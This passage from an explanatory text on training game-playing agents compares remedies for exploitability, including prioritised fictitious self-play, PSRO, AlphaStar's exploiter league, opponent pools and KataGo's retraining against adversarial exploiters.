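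The guarantee applies to the mixture as a whole, so its newest policy may still be as easy to exploit as always playing rock. The guarantee also assumes that the agent finds a best response each time. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, point out that reinforcement learning may get stuck before finding one. If no version learns to corner a retreating boxer, training against the mixture will give the agent no reason to stop retreating.

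An equal mixture also wastes many games on opponents that the agent already beats. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, therefore used *prioritised* fictitious self-play for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for that strategy game. Agent $A$ meets opponent $B$ with probability

$$\frac{f(P[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_C f(P[A \text{ beats } C])}, \qquad f(x) = (1-x)^p.$$

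The sum runs over all available opponents. An opponent that $A$ always beats gets no games, and a larger $p$ concentrates practice on the hardest opponents.

The invented fighters Hide and Engage show why the size of $p$ matters. Suppose the pool contains nine rushers and one trapper. Hide beats rushers 80% of the time and the trapper 5%. With $p = 1$, each rusher has a weight of 0.2 and the trapper has 0.95, so Hide meets the trapper in 0.95/2.75, or 35%, of its games instead of 10%. Engaging becomes the better choice once the trapper appears in more than 31% of games.

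But as the fighter engages more often, it loses less to the trapper, and the trapper's share falls again. If the fighter can mix the two styles, training settles where both do equally well. With $p = 1$, the fighter hides in 88% of bouts and beats the trapper only 10% of the time. With $p = 2$, it hides in 35% of bouts and beats the trapper 34% of the time. Above about $p = 6$, it stops hiding. Vinyals and colleagues describe the method as an approximation to preparing for the worst case, but in this example the approximation is poor when $p$ is low.

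*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) instead plays all the stored policies against each other, finds an equilibrium of the resulting payoff table, and trains a new policy to beat that equilibrium. Suppose the store holds three copies of rock and one of paper. The best response to an equal mixture of the four is paper, which adds nothing new. Because paper beats rock, the equilibrium puts all the weight on paper, and PSRO trains scissors.

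Neither method made Li and colleagues' *Street Fighter* agents safe from exploiters.

### A league with exploiters in it

Prioritising difficult opponents only helps if somebody has found them. DeepMind (2019) compares its solution to a player whose friends practise particular strategies to expose that player's flaws, even if those strategies would do badly against everyone else. AlphaStar's *league* gives some agents exactly this job:

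1. Every agent begins as a copy of a network that imitates human players, trained on 971,000 recorded games.
2. Main agents, one for each of the game's three races, try to beat everybody. They play 35% of their games against the current main agents and 50% against all the frozen players in the league, with the hardest coming up most often. The other 15% are against earlier opponents that they can no longer beat and past main exploiters. The league regularly saves a frozen copy of each main agent as a new player.
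3. Main exploiters, also one per race, try to beat only the main agents. When one wins less than 20% of its games, it can practise against the main agents' earlier copies, so that it has some wins to learn from. Once it beats all three main agents more than 70% of the time, or after 4 billion steps, the league saves a copy. The exploiter then starts again from the imitation network.
4. League exploiters, two per race, look for a strategy that no player in the league can handle. The league saves a copy once it beats every player more than 70% of the time, or after 2 billion steps. Each time, the exploiter has a 25% chance of starting again from the imitation network.

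The saved exploiters become opponents for the main agents, which keep playing each one until they stop losing to it. Restarting the exploiters makes the next one more likely to find a different weakness.

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of this design in a smaller version with one map and one race. They first compared ways of choosing opponents without any exploiters:

| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against any past version |
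|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1519 | 46% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1143 | 69% |
| Prioritised fictitious self-play | 1273 | 70% |
| Half latest version, half prioritised | 1540 | 71% |

Ordinary self-play has almost as high a rating as the mixed method, but its agents were much more likely to forget how to beat an old opponent. The last column shows this by averaging the lowest win rate over the course of training.

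Adding main exploiters to the mixed method raised the main agent's rating from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1824. In the full league, the main exploiters did worse as training went on, while the main agents did better against 17 human strategies that Vinyals and colleagues had kept out of training. Both trends suggest the main agents became harder to exploit. But each exploiter had only 4 billion steps before it restarted, so later ones may have run out of time to find weaknesses that still existed.

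The final AlphaStar agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players. They played under anonymous accounts, so their opponents had little chance to study them. Vinyals and colleagues say that these games did not measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play. Li and colleagues' league-trained *Street Fighter* agents lost nearly all of their games against new exploiters.

AlphaStar's league trained twelve agents at once for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's AI chips. Smaller leagues may lose some of the benefit. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a copy of the league with one main agent and four exploiters. The main agent kept improving, but the league contained far fewer distinct strategies than its developers wanted. Huang, Wu and colleagues at Tencent later gave each exploiter a particular goal and reported that this made them much better than AlphaStar's exploiters at finding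 weaknesses.

Many agents estimate how much reward to expect from each action, and *Minimax Exploiter* (Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues, 2024) uses the main agent's estimates to train exploiters faster. The exploiter receives a small extra reward for reaching situations where the frozen main agent's estimates are low. In duels in the game *For Honor*, this method produced 11 successful exploiters in each of three 24-hour runs. An exploiter counted as successful if it won 85% of its duels. With a reward for landing hits or a penalty for taking them, the best runs produced nine.

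This shortcut should work best on weaknesses that show up in the main agent's estimates of its position. KataGo typically rated its position as nearly won until just before it lost its ring of stones, so its estimates would have steered an exploiter away from that trick. Bairamian and colleagues give the extra reward a very low weight because they expect such estimates to be inaccurate.

### Opponents with different styles

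A developer can also decide in advance which kinds of opponent an agent should meet. The air hockey team first trained three agents, each with a different reward:

| Agent | Scoring a goal | Conceding a goal | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | +2/3 | −1 | −1/3 |
| Aggressive | +1 | −1 | −1/3 |
| Defensive | 0 | −1 | −1/3 |

The balanced agent's reward is slightly defensive because equal weights made agents hold the mallet near the middle of the table and chase the puck, which left the goal open against unfamiliar opponents. The team then trained a new balanced agent from scratch against a pool that began with 25 opponents: the organisers' baseline program and eight saved versions of each of the three agents.

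Every 1,000 episodes, the agent added a copy of itself to the pool, which could hold only 25 opponents. Once the pool was full, each new copy replaced a random opponent. If the original opponents could also be replaced, about nine of them would remain after 25 additions and about three after 50. The agent could slowly lose the variety of opponents it started with, and reserving some places for the original styles would prevent that.

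*Learning to Play Air Hockey* also compares a self-play agent with a specialist trained only against the baseline program. The specialist beat the baseline by an average of 14.5 goals to 0.1, while the self-play agent beat it by only 6.1 to 0.2. But the specialist lost to the self-play agent by an average of 14.3 to 0.7. This is strong evidence against training on a single opponent. It doesn't show how much the three styles contributed, because the comparison did not include a self-play agent trained without them.

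In the tournament, the team's program normally played the balanced policy, switching to the aggressive one when behind and the defensive one when well ahead. *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024) reports that each program played every other once per round and that teams could not change their programs during a round. This format tests a program against unfamiliar opponents, but not against one that adapts to it.

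An agent may learn poorly if it trains against too many defensive opponents. Bairamian and colleagues trained four main agents in *For Honor*, each alongside a different kind of exploiter, and matched the best of each kind over 1,000 duels per pair. The agent trained with hit-avoiding exploiters lost to all three others, winning only 21% of duels against the one trained with hit-seeking exploiters. These are single agents from the best of three runs, so luck may have affected the results, but Oh and colleagues' results in *Blade & Soul* also suggest that cautious partners provide too little practice against attacks.

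Two opponents can also behave differently and still present the same problem. Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, evolved both sides of *Pong* and two chasing games, and compared ways of choosing each generation's opponents. One method chose opponents that behaved differently from one another. A newer one played every candidate against the previous opponents, ranked those opponents by how well the candidate did against each, and chose candidates with different rankings. The newer method produced stronger and more varied players on both sides. It would count a boxer that circles left and one that circles right as the same if they did well against the same opponents, even though the older method would count them as different.

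Czempin and Gleave tested whether training against a large group of opponents protects an agent from new exploiters. The opponents had the same reward and design and differed only in their random starting networks. In Laser Tag, a small game where two players try to hit each other with a beam, an exploiter needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outperform an agent trained by self-play for 25 million steps. It needed almost twice as many to outperform an agent trained with 80 opponents.

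Each of the 80 opponents also trained for 25 million steps. The defence therefore required 2 billion extra training steps from the developer but added fewer than 15 million to the attacker's training, a ratio of more than 100 to 1. Exploiters that kept training eventually beat these agents on average. Czempin and Gleave argue that the extra training can still be acceptable if the developer limits how many games an attacker can play.

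In their second game, a chase with a real target and a decoy, two opponents worked as well as sixteen. They suggest that the number needed depends on how many broad strategies a game has. If so, a boxing agent might also need only a few opponents, but they would have to discover different strategies, because even eighty boxers that all learn to keep away would provide no practice against an attacker.

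### Retraining after an attack

Retraining has been tested most thoroughly on the Go program KataGo. After the first exploiters learned to capture its rings of stones, KataGo's developer started a small share of its self-play games from positions with such rings, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues attacked the resulting networks and tried two defences of their own.

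One defence was to train KataGo and its exploiter in turn. Researchers trained KataGo against the known exploiter, then trained the exploiter against the improved KataGo, and continued for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the exploiter and the rest against itself, to preserve its skill at ordinary Go. The other defence was to replace KataGo's type of neural network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and to train the new program from scratch.

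| Defence | Original exploiter's win rate | New exploiter's win rate | New exploiter's training, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions | 0% | 92% | 8% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | almost 0% | 81% | under 5% |
| Transformer network | 2.5% | 78% | – |

The win rates come from tests with different amounts of search, so we can't use them to rank the defences. The amount of search matters most for the program retrained over nine rounds. The exploiter that won 81% of games when this program examined 512 positions per move won only 4% when the program examined 4,096. But the exploiter from the ninth round, which used 26% as much computation as the program, still won 42% when the program examined 65,536.

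Most of the new exploiters still captured rings, but they varied the ring's size or position, or the stones inside it. People can defend against all of these variations in much the same way, but KataGo had to learn each one almost separately. One exploiter used a new tactic: it led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, then used a rule against repeating positions to stop it from recapturing. The exploiter won 91% of games after 6% as much training as its target.

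The developer then added positions from the two-stone trick and from another ring attack to KataGo's training. Another exploiter, which used a larger, longer ring, still won 56% of games against the next network, even when that network examined 65,536 positions per move.

The runner in You Shall Not Pass also learned to handle its first adversary and then lost to new ones. In Go, finding the attacks over the nine rounds took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for faster ways to produce many different attacks, or trying methods such as PSRO. They also suggest letting the program keep learning while people play against it. That would remove the fixed target that exploiters depend on, but it could introduce the new faults that developers freeze policies to avoid.

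None of these victims was passive. A boxer that retreats into corners might gain more from retraining, since learning to fight its way out of one corner could help it in others. But it might learn only to avoid that exploiter's approach, and its developers would need to train a new exploiter to find out whether it had.

### Costs and tests

The remedies differ greatly in cost, and researchers have tested most of them against new exploiters only in agents that were not known to be passive:

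| Remedy | Mainly addresses | Extra cost | Result against new exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary skill reward, draw penalty | Passivity | Almost none | OpenAI's robots had both and still lost |
| Old versions, fictitious self-play | Too few opponents | Storing old copies | 95–100% exploiter wins in *Street Fighter* |
| PSRO | Too few opponents | Matches between all stored policies | 88–97% exploiter wins in *Street Fighter* |
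| Group of $n$ opponents | Exploitability | $n$ times the agent's own training | Exploiters needed longer in Laser Tag |
| League with exploiters | Exploitability | Several more agents | 94% exploiter wins in *Street Fighter*; AlphaStar untested |
| Opponents with set styles | Passivity and exploitability | At least one more agent per style | Untested in air hockey and *Blade & Soul* |
| Retraining against an exploiter | Exploitability | Mostly the search for attacks | New exploiters won in Go and You Shall Not Pass |

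The skill reward and draw penalty may have worked as intended despite the result in the first row. OpenAI's runner ran at the line and its wrestlers tackled their opponents, so these robots did engage. They lost because they reacted badly to opponents they had not learned to handle, a problem neither remedy was designed to fix.
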